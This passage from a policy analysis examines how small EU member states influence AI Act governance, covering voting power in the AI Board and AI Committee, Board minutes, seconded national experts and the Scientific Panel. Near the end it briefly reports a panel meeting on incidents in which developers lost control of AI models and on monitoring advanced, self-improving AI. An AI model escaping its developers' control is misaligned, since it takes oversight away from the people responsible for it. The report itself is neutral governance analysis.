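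Any 13 states can deny a draft its qualified majority, because at most 14 then remain in favour. The 13 smallest together have less than 10 per cent of the population. A group of four or more states can also do it if together they have more than 35 per cent of the population.

This four-state rule occasionally makes a small state valuable. France had 69.1 million people in January 2026 (Pison, *In France, as in Europe as a whole, net migration offsets*), and Italy had 58.9 million a year earlier (Ednews, *EU's population exceeds 450M in 2025*). Together with Germany, they make up about 47 per cent of the EU's population. If only these three oppose a draft, it still counts as having a qualified majority. To block it, they need a fourth state, which could be Malta. But Malta could not ask for much in return, because any of the other 23 states could take its place.

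What happens after a vote depends on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), which sets out the "examination procedure" that the AI Act uses:

1. The Commission sends the Committee a draft, normally at least 14 days before the meeting. A Commission official chairs the meeting without a vote. Until the Committee gives its opinion, any state can propose amendments, and the chair must explain what became of them.
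2. If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it. If a qualified majority opposes it, the Commission may not. If there is neither, the Committee has given "no opinion", and the Commission may generally adopt the draft unless a simple majority of the member states opposes it.
3. If the Committee has blocked the draft, the Commission can come back with an amended version or take the draft to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again.
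4. In the appeal committee, only a qualified majority against the draft stops it. If there is again no opinion, the Commission may go ahead.

Under this procedure, population has little effect on whether the Commission can go ahead after the first vote. The Commission must stop if 14 states oppose the draft but may adopt it if only 13 do, whatever the size of those states. Germany, France, Italy and Spain can together deny the draft a qualified majority, but they need ten more states to stop it.

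Population matters a great deal in the appeal committee. The 14 smallest states that stopped the draft in the first vote would need one more state and another 53 percentage points of the EU's population to stop it again. Even the 22 states outside the five largest could not stop it, since they have only about a third of the EU's people. So small states can delay the Commission and make it explain itself, but they need large allies to defeat it.

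As an exception, the Commission may not adopt a draft that concerns the protection of human health or safety if the first vote produces no opinion. A government might argue that rules for testing dangerous AI models fall under this exception. The argument seems weaker for a rulebook about access, deadlines and fines than for a safety standard.

The Commission does use its freedom to go ahead. In 2018 the appeal committee considered 12 drafts on health and consumer policy, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. It gave no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted 11. These were old disputes in fields other than AI, and governments may have been content to let the Commission take the blame. The Commission has complained about having to make sensitive decisions when member states will not take a position.

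The July 2026 rulebook did not get that far, because the Committee supported it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that national officials were due to discuss the procedures on 15 December 2025, about seven months before the Commission adopted them. According to interviews by Bunse and colleagues, small states have usually had their best chance of changing a Commission draft at this early stage. A small state can also normally insist, on its own, on a meeting if the Committee's chair tries to settle a matter in writing, a power it lacked on the Board.

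### How often one vote decides the outcome

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter could change the result by changing its vote. Suppose three states have 4, 3 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 5. Any two can pass it, so all three have the same power, even though one has twice as many votes as another.

On the AI Board, Malta's vote decides the outcome only when the other 26 states split evenly, with 13 on each side. There are 67,108,864 ways for 26 states to vote yes or no, and 10,400,600 of them are even splits:

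10,400,600 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.155

Under a simple majority with one vote per state, Malta and Germany each decide the outcome in 15.5 per cent of the 67 million possible combinations of the other 26 states' votes. A qualified majority in the AI Committee requires both enough states and enough of the EU's population. Under that rule, Malta is decisive in about 2 million of the combinations and Germany in about 14 million.

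| Decision | Votes needed | Malta decides | Germany decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board adopts an opinion | 14 states | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| AI Committee supports a draft | Qualified majority | about 3% | about 21% |
| AI Committee stops a draft at the first vote | 14 states | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Appeal committee stops a draft for good | Qualified majority | about 3% | about 21% |

Many studies rescale the scores so that they add up to 100 per cent across all states. On that scale, each state has 3.7 per cent on the Board, while in a qualified-majority vote Germany has about 12 per cent and Malta about 1.7 per cent.

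Germany is about seven times as powerful as Malta in a qualified-majority vote, although it has more than 140 times as many people. Nearly all of Malta's voting power comes from the requirement that at least 15 states vote in favour, because Malta is sometimes the fifteenth. Its population almost never changes the result.

These figures are calculated as if every state voted yes or no at random, independently of the others. Real governments have allies, abstain, and mostly try to avoid a vote. If Malta always votes with the majority, its formal chance of being decisive is a poor measure of its influence. The index also leaves out the Commission's power to write the draft, and the expertise that might persuade the Commission to change it. A Maltese official who spots a flaw in a testing rule and proposes a good amendment may achieve more than Malta's vote could.

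The index also doesn't account for what the states are voting on. Malta scores five times as high on the Board as it does in a qualified-majority vote, but the Commission can disregard the Board's opinion. Malta and Germany both score zero when the Office decides whether to test a particular model.

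## What the AI Board's records show, 2024 to 2026

The AI Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026. Its minutes and official meeting summaries are the closest thing to a public account of how member states use their rights under the AI Act, but they are patchy. The AI Office drafts the minutes, which seldom name the state that made a point, and there is no record of the phone calls before meetings in which governments can get their way.

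At most meetings the Commission presented its plans and the member states reacted. The first meeting dealt mainly with the Board's own organisation and general AI policy, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024). For the second, the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024) lists presentations by Malta, Finland and Slovenia on how they planned to organise national supervision, and another on the code of practice for general-purpose models. By autumn 2026 the Board was spending more time on advanced AI. In September it discussed the Commission's enforcement work and a new action plan on cybersecurity, as The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reported. In November it reviewed new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's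 *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

The AI Office has been able to evaluate models since August 2026, but the Commission's summary of the November meeting mentions no consultation with the Board about a planned evaluation. The Office may have consulted the Board in writing, or it may not have planned an evaluation yet. Consultations could start soon, because the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents that month (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

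### One meeting in detail

The Board held its third meeting in Brussels on 24 March 2025, from 10.00 to 16.45, with Poland in the chair. According to the minutes, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), all 12 small member states attended. The only member state absent was Romania, which has about 19 million people.

Members made several requests and complaints, and the minutes list next steps for most agenda items. Comparing the next steps with the requests and complaints gives a rough idea of what members got.

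| What members raised | What the AI Office or the Board agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Guidance on the bodies that approve testing organisations, and a coordinated approach to penalties | The Office would work on guidance for both |
| The importance of technical standards | A separate item at the next meeting |
| More consultation of member states, and longer consultation periods | Two online briefings in April |
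| Too few resources, and difficulty finding technical experts | No specific step |
| Closer collaboration on AI safety | No specific step |

The Office was ready to explain and advise, but it did not promise members more time or help them find experts. One of the two briefings covered guidelines that the Commission had already published in February. That briefing could help a state understand the guidelines, but it came too late for the state to change them.

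The item closest to model evaluation was a technical briefing by the Office's AI safety team on recent developments. Members asked questions and showed "keen interest" in working more closely with the team. This was the only substantive item for which the minutes list no next steps. The Office may have followed up informally, but a small state hoping to learn how to test models left the meeting without a date or a named contact for further work.

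The complaints about expertise fit resource-dependence theory, since states that lack experts have to ask the Commission for guidance. But the minutes attribute these complaints only to "AI Board members", so some could have come from large states such as Germany.

The Board took five decisions that day, all by consensus. It adopted the agenda, a plan for joint communication about the Act, and the terms of reference for several sub-groups. It also approved a new sub-group to review the Board's rules and an observer for the sub-group on regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing products under supervision). It postponed a decision on whether staff of two European Parliament committees could attend as observers.

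Governments had settled some of this beforehand. The sub-groups had already discussed their terms of reference, and the communication plan came out of an earlier briefing. If Cyprus had won a change at that stage, the Board would have approved the amended text, and the minutes would look the same as if Cyprus had never spoken.

One member made suggestions about the level of detail in the minutes. The Board agreed that a member who wants its position recorded must ask for this while speaking. The March minutes do not attribute any position to a named member. A government that relies on the AI Office for advice may well prefer to criticise it anonymously, but anonymity makes it much harder for outsiders to trace a small state's influence.

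The sub-groups also take up staff time. In July 2025 the AI Office asked every state to name a technical-level representative and a substitute for each of two more sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities, by 15 September (European Commission, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, 2025). A small ministry cannot spare a different specialist for every group, so it will often send the same overworked person to several, or somebody who does not know the subject.

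### The code of practice in August 2025

The Board's most important decision on general-purpose models concerned the code of practice, which independent experts wrote to help developers meet their duties. For the most capable models, the code calls for adversarial testing, simulations and reproducible evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*. A state that changed the code could therefore change how every leading developer tests its models.

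The experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), pointed out. The Commission published the code in July. On 1 August the Commission and the Board both confirmed that it was adequate.

There is no sign that the Board's assessment changed the text of the code. The law firm Paul Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, had told its clients that member states still had to approve the code but that nobody expected changes to the text. The Commission noted in its opinion that the Board would issue a separate assessment, so the Commission had evidently reached its conclusion without waiting for the Board's. A refusal would also have left developers without an approved code on the day before their duties began, and few governments would have wanted to be responsible for that.

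The Board's voting procedure also made objections less likely. The European Commission lists no Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October 2025, so the members probably approved the code in a written vote. Under the 2024 rules, silence in such a vote counted as agreement, so a state with nobody available to read the code in late July would have been counted as approving it.

Member states had a better chance to influence the text while the experts were still drafting it. In March 2025 Board members welcomed changes in the third draft, and the Office arranged a briefing on it for 3 April. The minutes do not record whether any member had asked for those changes.

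The evidence is somewhat better for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) reports that the code's second draft included contributions member states had sent through the Board. The Board reviewed the final version in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*, and confirmed about a month later that it was adequate. So member states did affect the text. But hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners also commented, and the Commission did not identify which contributions came from which government. Even the part Cyprus played in the changes is unknown, though it chaired the Board at the time.

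Both episodes fit the finding by Bunse and colleagues that small states do best before the Commission has a finished text. By the time the Board gave its formal approval, little was left to negotiate.

### The contest over the Board's rules

Member states' representatives "significantly amended" the Board's draft rules of procedure to reduce the Commission's influence, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board’s procedures, structure* (2024), citing internal documents. The rules adopted that September still let the Commission's AI Office draft the agenda and minutes and chair the sub-groups.

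In March 2025 one representative, unnamed in the minutes, proposed a sub-group to review the Board's rules of procedure. Several others supported the proposal, and the Board agreed. Nine days later the AI Office wrote to the member states' ambassadors asking for nominations (European Commission, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Rules of Procedure’ AI Board sub-group*, 2025). The Office would also chair the sub-group, whose subject included the Office's own powers.

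Austria's plan became public that October. It would have clarified the AI Office's role, changed how the Board met and made decisions, and redefined its relations with the working groups. Bertuzzi wrote in *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* (2025) that the plan could shift considerable influence from the Commission to an elected chair, but that it was unclear how many states supported it. Senior officials were due to discuss the plan on 24 October, the date of the Board's fifth meeting.

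Austria has about nine million people, so it falls outside the definition of a small state used here. It is still the fourteenth-smallest member and has much the same interest as Denmark or Finland in a Board that the Commission does not run. Changing the rules takes 18 votes, and Austria and the 13 smaller states have only 14 between them, so it needed votes from larger states as well.

The Board endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026, 20 months after the first proposal. Members will now elect their chair for a two-year term. The Commission's announcement lists this as one of several "notable changes" but does not describe the others, so it is unclear whether the AI Office still drafts the agenda and chairs the sub-groups, or whether members get their papers more than seven days ahead.

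These details determine how much the member states won, because an elected chair was coming anyway. In 2024 the European Artificial Intelligence Board had committed to choosing a new way of selecting its chair by 1 January 2026 and to starting a full review of its rules after two years, in September 2026. Two weeks before the article on Austria's plan, Bertuzzi had reported in *EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head* (2025) that an elected head was likely from early 2026. Austria added the proposal to give the elected chair powers that the AI Office held. If the new chair still works from an agenda written by the Office, Austria got only the part of its plan that was already expected.

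The dispute shows that governments noticed the Commission's control of procedure and cared enough to spend nearly two years on it. This is evidence that consensus on the Board does not necessarily mean governments are content. But a medium-sized state led the only publicly known attempt to change this, and there is no record of what part Malta, Estonia or any other small state played.

### Rotation or election

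From late 2024 the chair rotated every six months with the presidency of the Council, passing from Hungary to Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland. Three of these five are small states, and none had to campaign for the job.

The guarantee was weaker than it looked, because the 2024 rules named only Hungary, Poland and Denmark, and a new system was expected to be ready by 2026. Cyprus and Ireland apparently got their turns because the Board was late with that system. Lithuania, which takes over the Council presidency in January 2027, would have been next if the rotation had continued, but the next Board meeting, expected in early March, will follow the new rules.

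Under a six-month rotation among 27 members, each state's turn comes every 13 and a half years, and the 12 small states would together hold the chair about 44 per cent of the time. An elected Board will have six or seven chairs over the same period, so small states would need to win about three of those elections to keep their share. Giving every state one two-year term would take 54 years, so most small states will not hold the post within a normal official's career.

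But a six-month turn as chair gave a country little influence. Cyprus and Ireland each chaired two meetings. The chair had some say over the agenda and deadlines and could require the AI Office to call a meeting, but a new chair with only two meetings to run will mostly follow the secretariat's advice. At the recent rate of four meetings a year, an elected chair will run about eight, which is enough to learn which papers always arrive late and insist on getting them sooner.

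While Cyprus chaired the Board, it also held the Council presidency and led the member states' negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, an advantage that an elected chair may lack. In March 2026 its officials briefed the other Board members on the progress of those talks. A future chair from Cyprus would not have this second role unless the election coincided with the country's presidency.

If each state has one vote, as in the Board's other decisions, small states could do well in the elections, especially as the compromise candidates the Economist's column described. For Malta, finding somebody senior who can spend two years on the work may be harder than winning the vote. The Commission's announcement also omits the majority a candidate needs and whether a chair can stand again.

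On balance, small states probably gain from the change even when one of them does not hold the chair. They have more to fear from a powerful secretariat than from an Austrian or Dutch chair, because large administrations can check the Office's papers themselves and small ones often cannot. The gain depends on the chair having real powers and keeping some independence from the Office after two years of working with it every week.

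### Which states named their authorities on time

Small states generally set up their national authorities faster than large ones, which would be unlikely if they simply lacked the capacity to take part.

Most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Germany missed the deadline. In *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance* (2025), Kroet listed the only seven countries whose contact points the Commission had published by mid-September: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. All except Spain are small.

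By spring 2026, Italy was the only new country on the list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, and three of the eight entries were still provisional. The list understated progress. Denmark, for example, was missing, although a Danish law naming the authorities had been in force since 2 August 2025.

The Future of Life Institute kept a fuller count, which covers both market surveillance and notifying authorities. Sorting its results of 17 June 2026 by population gives a clear pattern:

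| | Both authorities named | Proposals, announcements or one authority | Neither named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small states | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 larger states | 2 | 9 | 4 |

The seven small states that had finished were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Italy and Hungary were the only larger ones. If nine states had finished at random, seven or more would be small only about 2 per cent of the time.

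Small governments may find it easier to agree on who should supervise AI. Cyprus gave all the main roles to its Commissioner of Communications. Germany's cabinet, by contrast, adopted a draft law in February 2026 that still had to pass both chambers of parliament. But a simple structure cannot be the whole explanation, since Ireland named 15 market surveillance authorities and still finished early. Ireland then added a central body, the AI Office of Ireland, under a law signed on 21 July 2026, according to its Department of Enterprise (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began less than two weeks later.

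Naming an authority also costs much less than staffing one. The Institute's count does not measure how many people in Nicosia or Valletta can read a technical report on a model, and Board members said in March 2025 that they lacked expertise.

Still, a state without a market surveillance authority cannot use its right to ask the Commission to act on a model. In June 2026 Malta had such an authority. Estonia, the small state with the strongest reputation in digital policy, did not, so no Estonian authority could yet have made the request for the Estonian company in the earlier example.

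### Building a coalition elsewhere

Small states can also organise outside the Board. Ministers from the D9+, an informal group of digitally ambitious EU governments, met in Luxembourg on 8 June 2026. Fourteen ministers or their deputies signed the group's *Luxembourg Declaration* (2026). Seven represented small states: Luxembourg, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Cyprus, Ireland and Slovenia. The others came from Belgium, Czechia, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden.

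Fourteen states are enough to win a vote on the Board or to block a Commission draft at the first vote in the AI Committee. The group includes two of the EU's five largest members, Spain and Poland, so its small states have the kind of large allies that Bunse and colleagues found useful. Malta, Latvia and Lithuania did not sign, nor did Germany, France or Italy.

The ministers used this weight to call for simpler digital rules, fewer critical dependencies on foreign technology and better protection of children online. They also wanted the EU to examine how efficiently it governs digital policy. The declaration does not mention the AI Board, the AI Office's tests or who should see the results. It is evidence that small states can form a coalition of the right size, but they have not yet formed one to influence model evaluation.

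The ministers also supported the "ongoing omnibus process". The following month, the AI part of that process moved more supervision to Brussels and ended the member states' binding vote on codes of practice. Shelter theory predicts that small states will accept such a trade. But the ministers argued mainly for reducing burdens on companies and citizens, and the process covered several other digital laws, so their support is weak evidence that they wanted a stronger AI Office.

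Estonia signed, but in a footnote under its own name it rejected general age limits for social media and any disproportionate measure that would make all users verify their age or identity. If Estonia had objected similarly at the AI Board, the objection would have appeared in the minutes as coming from "one AI Board member" unless Estonia had asked to be named.

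## Seconded national experts and the Scientific Panel

In March 2025, AI Board members told the AI Office that they wanted to work more closely with its safety team. A government can arrange this for at least one of its officials by seconding them to the Office. A seconded national expert works for the Commission for a few years while remaining employed at home. Small states also have nationals on the Scientific Panel, which advises the Office. Neither a seconded official nor a panel member may take instructions from a government, so a small state can benefit only from what these people learn, draft or notice.

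### Lending an official to the AI Office

In May 2024 the European Commission (2024) wrote to member states' ambassadors to ask for 20 national experts for the new AI Office. It wanted six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. The secondments were for one year, with possible extensions of up to four years.

Even the policy specialists could work on models. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2024) lists drafting guidelines, contributing to codes of practice and joining the teams that investigate breaches, and adds that they may also carry out evaluations.

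Candidates need three years of relevant experience and at least a year with their current employer, which normally has to be a public administration. The Commission takes people from universities and research institutes only by exception. This is awkward for a small country whose best AI specialists work at a university. Its ministry could hire one, but would then have to wait a year before seconding that person to the Commission.

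Experts cannot apply directly to the Commission for a secondment. Their government forwards applications through its mission in Brussels. The unit with the vacancy then draws up a shortlist and usually interviews the candidates, according to Suvarierol and van den Berg's chapter on Dutch experts, *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, in *The New Eurocrats* (2008). A small state can therefore propose candidates, but the Commission decides whether to take them.

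The expert's home employer keeps paying their salary. For all 20 posts in the 2024 call, the Commission offered allowances towards the cost of living abroad. It also advertises "cost-free" posts without allowances, including some in its agriculture and climate departments (European Commission, 2025). For these posts, the ministry has to cover the extra costs itself or find an official willing to do without the money, which is easier for a rich government than for a poor one.

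A later vacancy, described in the European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025), was for two years in the Office's unit for AI innovation policy. The tasks include serving as a contact point for member states and preparing material for AI Board meetings. A Maltese official in this post could write a paper that reaches the Maltese government a week before the Board discusses it. The official would learn a lot about how the Board works but little about testing models.

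All of these experts must work solely in the Commission's interests, refuse instructions from home and keep its information confidential. The basic rules date from 2008, and the European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026), for a post in its statistics department, still cites them.

### How many experts each country sends

The best figures by country are old. In 2006 the Commission had 1,077 national experts, equal to almost a tenth of its policy officials. Suvarierol and van den Berg counted 62 from the Netherlands, or 5.8 per cent of the total, when the country had 3.6 per cent of the EU's population. The Netherlands therefore had nearly four experts per million inhabitants, compared with an EU average of a little over two. Britain had 105 experts at the Commission in 1998, or slightly under two per million, according to UK parliamentary records.

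The Dutch did well partly because they had expertise the Commission wanted in fields such as transport and agriculture. Dutch experts also live close enough to Brussels to take a job there without moving their families. Luxembourg has the same advantage, but Cyprus, Malta and Estonia do not.

The total has probably grown since then. euemployment.eu's *How many people work for the European Commission?* counts 2,002 national experts and special advisers, about 6 per cent of the staff. Some departments rely on national experts more than others. The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report* gives their share as around 10 per cent in sensitive areas of the departments for home affairs, financial services and taxation.

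Even at the Dutch rate, Malta would have about two experts in the whole Commission and Estonia about five. The Commission has dozens of departments, so there is a good chance that neither country would have anyone at the AI Office, let alone in the unit that tests models.

It is unclear which countries filled the 20 posts advertised in 2024. Had the posts been allocated by population, Germany would have received nearly four and the 12 small states fewer than two between them. But the call did not set quotas, so a small state with a suitable candidate could easily get more than its share. A single Estonian, for example, would have filled 5 per cent of the posts, while Estonia has 0.3 per cent of the EU's population.

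### What it costs to lend one person

Suppose that an authority with six staff and an authority with 200 each lend one specialist to the AI Office for two years. The share of capacity that each gives up is:

1 / 6 ≈ 16.7 per cent

1 / 200 = 0.5 per cent

When each authority lends one person, the small one loses a share of its staff 33 times as large. To lose the same share, the large one would have to lend 33 people, more than the Commission requested from the entire EU in 2024.

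The small authority also has more trouble covering for the person who leaves. If it hires a replacement, it pays seven salaries for the work of six people, and it has to find a specialist who will accept a temporary job. A colleague can probably take over in the authority of 200, but the authority of six may have lost the only person who could understand a technical report on a model.

On the other hand, the small authority has more to gain. An expert learns about as much in Brussels whichever authority sent them. If both experts return, one in six of the small authority's staff will have worked inside the AI Office, compared with one in 200 at the large one. Lending an expert can therefore be worthwhile for a small state, but it is much riskier than for a large one, and the state benefits mainly if the expert returns.

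### Where the experts' loyalty lies

Researchers have worried less about small states than about whether governments use seconded officials to manipulate the Commission. In early 2011, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys sent a survey to all 1,098 national experts then at the Commission and received about 400 replies (*National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, 2015). They asked the experts how far they acted as representatives of the Commission and of their own government, and how much weight they gave to the interests of each when making a proposal. On both questions, the experts leaned towards the Commission.

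In the survey, experts who felt they were on an equal footing with permanent staff behaved more like Commission officials. How the Commission treated them mattered more than whether they planned to go back to their old jobs. There was only weak evidence that those who planned to go back were more careful to please their government.

Three smaller surveys asked about loyalty in more detail. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, in *The Compound Machinery of Government*, combined replies from 72 Nordic experts, mostly Swedes and Norwegians, with replies from 46 Dutch experts in Brussels and 44 who had left. (They give a total of 169, which seems to include seven former experts who received the questionnaire but did not return it.) These are the percentages who felt very or fairly strong loyalty to each body:

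| Loyalty to | Nordic experts in Brussels | Dutch experts in Brussels | Former Dutch experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own unit | 84 | 98 | 90 |
| The Commission as a whole | 69 | 70 | 42 |
| The EU as a whole | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Their home ministry | no figure | 73 | 77 |
| Their home government | 5 | 13 | 45 |

The researchers conclude that national loyalties are fairly weak while experts are in Brussels. This conclusion depends on counting loyalty to the home ministry as loyalty to a policy field, such as transport, rather than to the country. But slightly more of the Dutch experts in Brussels felt loyal to their ministry than to the Commission as a whole. A small authority that lends its AI specialist has little reason to mind if that person feels no loyalty to the prime minister. It needs the specialist to feel loyal to the authority, and on the Dutch figures most would.

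The same sorting affects the results on contacts. About half of the Dutch experts in Brussels were in touch at least weekly with home ministries working in their field, compared with 6 per cent of the Nordic experts. The relationship between experts and the people at home therefore varies, and it seems to depend a good deal on what each government does to maintain it.

All these answers come from the experts themselves, whose contracts forbid them to serve their governments. An expert who did so would be reluctant to admit it in a survey. People who volunteer for a few years in Brussels probably also liked the EU to begin with.

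The general pattern has exceptions. *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys 2016) found that experts were more likely to see themselves as representing their government if their country preferred to keep regulatory powers at the national level. *Working for Europe?* (Suvarierol, Busuioc and Groenleer 2013), which draws on interviews and surveys of officials in the Commission and EU agencies, argues that career arrangements also shape how far officials adopt a European outlook, because those arrangements determine how officials deal with the institution around them. An expert on a one-year secondment may therefore keep a more national outlook than a permanent official of the same nationality.

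Small states are probably better off if the experts are loyal to the Commission. If experts followed orders from home, the countries with the most experts and the best organisation would benefit most. Malta, for example, could lose more from four German experts taking instructions from Berlin than it could gain from one Maltese expert taking instructions from Valletta. Dutch and Scandinavian experts told Trondal and colleagues that France made far more use of its experts than the Dutch and Scandinavian governments did, and a Swedish government agency found that the British government coordinated its experts centrally.

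A small state can be well organised too. One former Dutch expert thought that Ireland had as good a grip on its nationals in the Commission as France did. But this is one foreigner's impression, and it seems to refer to Irish officials in general, not only to those on secondment.

### What an expert can do for a small state

Suvarierol and van den Berg supplemented their surveys with 28 interviews, which show how an expert can help the home government without taking orders from it.

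Seconded national experts can help a small state by giving it early information. Dutch experts described themselves as antennas and sounding boards, and five of the eight interviewed in Brussels said colleagues at home often used them as a help desk. Some told their ministries what the Commission was planning, which gave the ministries time to prepare amendments or look for allies. Small states are most effective early in the process, so a few weeks' warning could help them more than a vote.

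Seconded experts also inform the Commission about their home states. Commission officials used to ask the Dutch experts whether the Netherlands would accept a proposal. A Cypriot expert could tell colleagues at the AI Office that an authority of six people cannot complete a procedure in five days. The Office might then change the deadline before Cyprus had to complain at the Board.

This kind of exchange works much better for general rules than for the evaluation of a particular model. An expert who told the Cypriot government which model the Office planned to test could expose business secrets and warn the developer. Leaks do happen, and one former Dutch expert reported that a head of unit in the Commission had used him to pass information to his home organisation. But a government that learned of an evaluation this way could hardly mention it at the Board.

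Drafting is probably the more promising way to influence evaluations. The Dutch experts said they needed no instructions, because they naturally approached a problem as somebody trained in the Netherlands would. Experts always worked below head of unit, and their superiors could change a draft, but the Dutch experts thought the general spirit of a text usually survived.

An Estonian specialist helping the AI Office write a test for dangerous advice could suggest running it in Estonian as well as English. If the Office agreed, it would test every developer's model that way. This would be voice in the full sense without breaking the duty of loyalty, because a safeguard that fails in Estonian is a problem for the EU and not just for Estonia.

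However, the Dutch experts mostly worked on legislation and policy, and there is no comparable study of the AI Office. The Office may give its experts less freedom to design tests than other departments gave the Dutch experts to draft proposals.

However an expert tries to help, somebody at home has to take an interest. "Out of sight, out of mind" was a very common description of the home ministry's attitude, and about half of the former Dutch experts thought their employer had not cared enough about what it could gain. One knew his boss was visiting his department in Brussels, but the boss never stopped by his office. Another said his ministry had told its staff to avoid him in Brussels in case he passed on confidential information. The Swedish ministry sometimes did not know whom Sweden had sent, because agencies lent people without telling it.

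Keeping track of one expert should be easier for a small administration than keeping track of 60 is for a large one. But a small administration's officials are also busier, and a regular newsletter from the expert in Brussels will not help if nobody at home has time to read it.

### Skills that come home, or don't

An expert who has spent two years at the AI Office could come back able to plan a test, judge its results and spot a weak argument from a developer. Confidentiality rules prevent the expert from revealing what the Office found in a particular model, but the expert can still use these general skills. They may be the largest benefit of secondment for a small state, because they make it less dependent on Brussels for years afterwards.

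The Dutch results are discouraging. Of 43 former experts, only 27, or 63 per cent, still worked for the organisation that had lent them. Two of the others had retired and four had moved to other public bodies in the Netherlands, so the country did not lose everyone who left. But the true share who stayed may have been lower, because the researchers had no complete list of former experts and found them through personal contacts. People who had stayed in their ministries were probably easier to find.

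If the same rate applied to the authority of six, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of losing its specialist after lending that person out. AI specialists may be even harder to keep. Only four of the Dutch experts had gone to the private sector, but few of them are likely to have had offers like those AI companies now make to people who know how regulators test models.

Poor career prospects were one reason for leaving. Among the former Dutch experts, 57 per cent still had the same rank as before they went to Brussels, and only 11 per cent had risen by two ranks. Suvarierol and van den Berg had no comparison group of similar officials who had stayed at home, so they could not tell how much of this was due to the secondment. But many experts felt that their employers had forgotten them or had no suitable job for them. A small authority may also have no higher post to offer.

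Contacts in Brussels also faded quickly. Over 40 per cent of former experts used theirs once a year or never, although they had been back for only about two years on average. The usual reason was that their new job had nothing to do with the old one.

The Dutch agriculture ministry did better, keeping seven of its eight former experts. It had a more consistent policy for their return and gave some a promotion that matched their experience. Eight people are too few to prove that the policy worked, but it would not cost much to copy. Before an expert leaves, Malta could agree on which job will be waiting and whom the expert will train.

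### Nationals on the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel's nationality rules favour small states. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps each country at three nationals. It also guarantees each member state at least one, provided the country has a qualified applicant and the panel covers the necessary fields. The same limits apply to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the EU's single market. Nationals of all these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

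The panel the Commission appointed in June 2026 has 47 members from the EU, two from Iceland and Norway, none from Liechtenstein, and 11 from elsewhere.

| Members per country | EU member states |
|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia |

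The 12 small states have 14 members between them. This is 30 per cent of the members from the EU, although these states have only 8 per cent of its population. Malta has one member for fewer than 600,000 people, and Germany has one for every 28 million.

These numbers are less impressive because the members do not represent their countries, and governments did not even nominate them. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), people applied individually through an online form. A public authority could at most supply a letter confirming an applicant's expertise. Members cannot send substitutes, and only the Commission can dismiss them. Malta could not recall the Maltese member for voting against its wishes, and often would not know how that member had voted.

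A member's nationality also reveals little about where that person works. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* lists him as a member of the centre's staff, along with Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who is Italian, and José Hernández-Orallo, who is Spanish. Three members counted under three different EU countries therefore work at the same research centre in Britain, outside the EU. Ireland has a national in an important position, but his appointment does not give it a laboratory in Dublin that can test models.

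The chair has some influence. The Commission consults him when it chooses members for a task, and he can ask for a public hearing if at least three members want one. The Commission appointed him on the recommendation of the panel's members. Ireland had no formal say in the appointment, and he must act independently of Ireland and of AI developers.

Most members might never see confidential material from a developer. To request it, the member leading a task needs the support of at least a third of the panel, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the AI Office agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the task leader and the contributors may read them. The Estonian member will not see the documents unless the Commission has put her on that task, and even then she may not discuss them with the Estonian government.

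A member from a small state can still change what the Office examines. Any member may start work on a qualified alert, though issuing it takes 31 of the 60 votes. The European Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel also discussed how well people can monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself. The members from Malta and Cyprus had the same right to take part as the others, at a time when their governments had few other ways to join such a discussion. But that right belonged to the experts, so their governments gained from it only if the experts happened to share their concerns.

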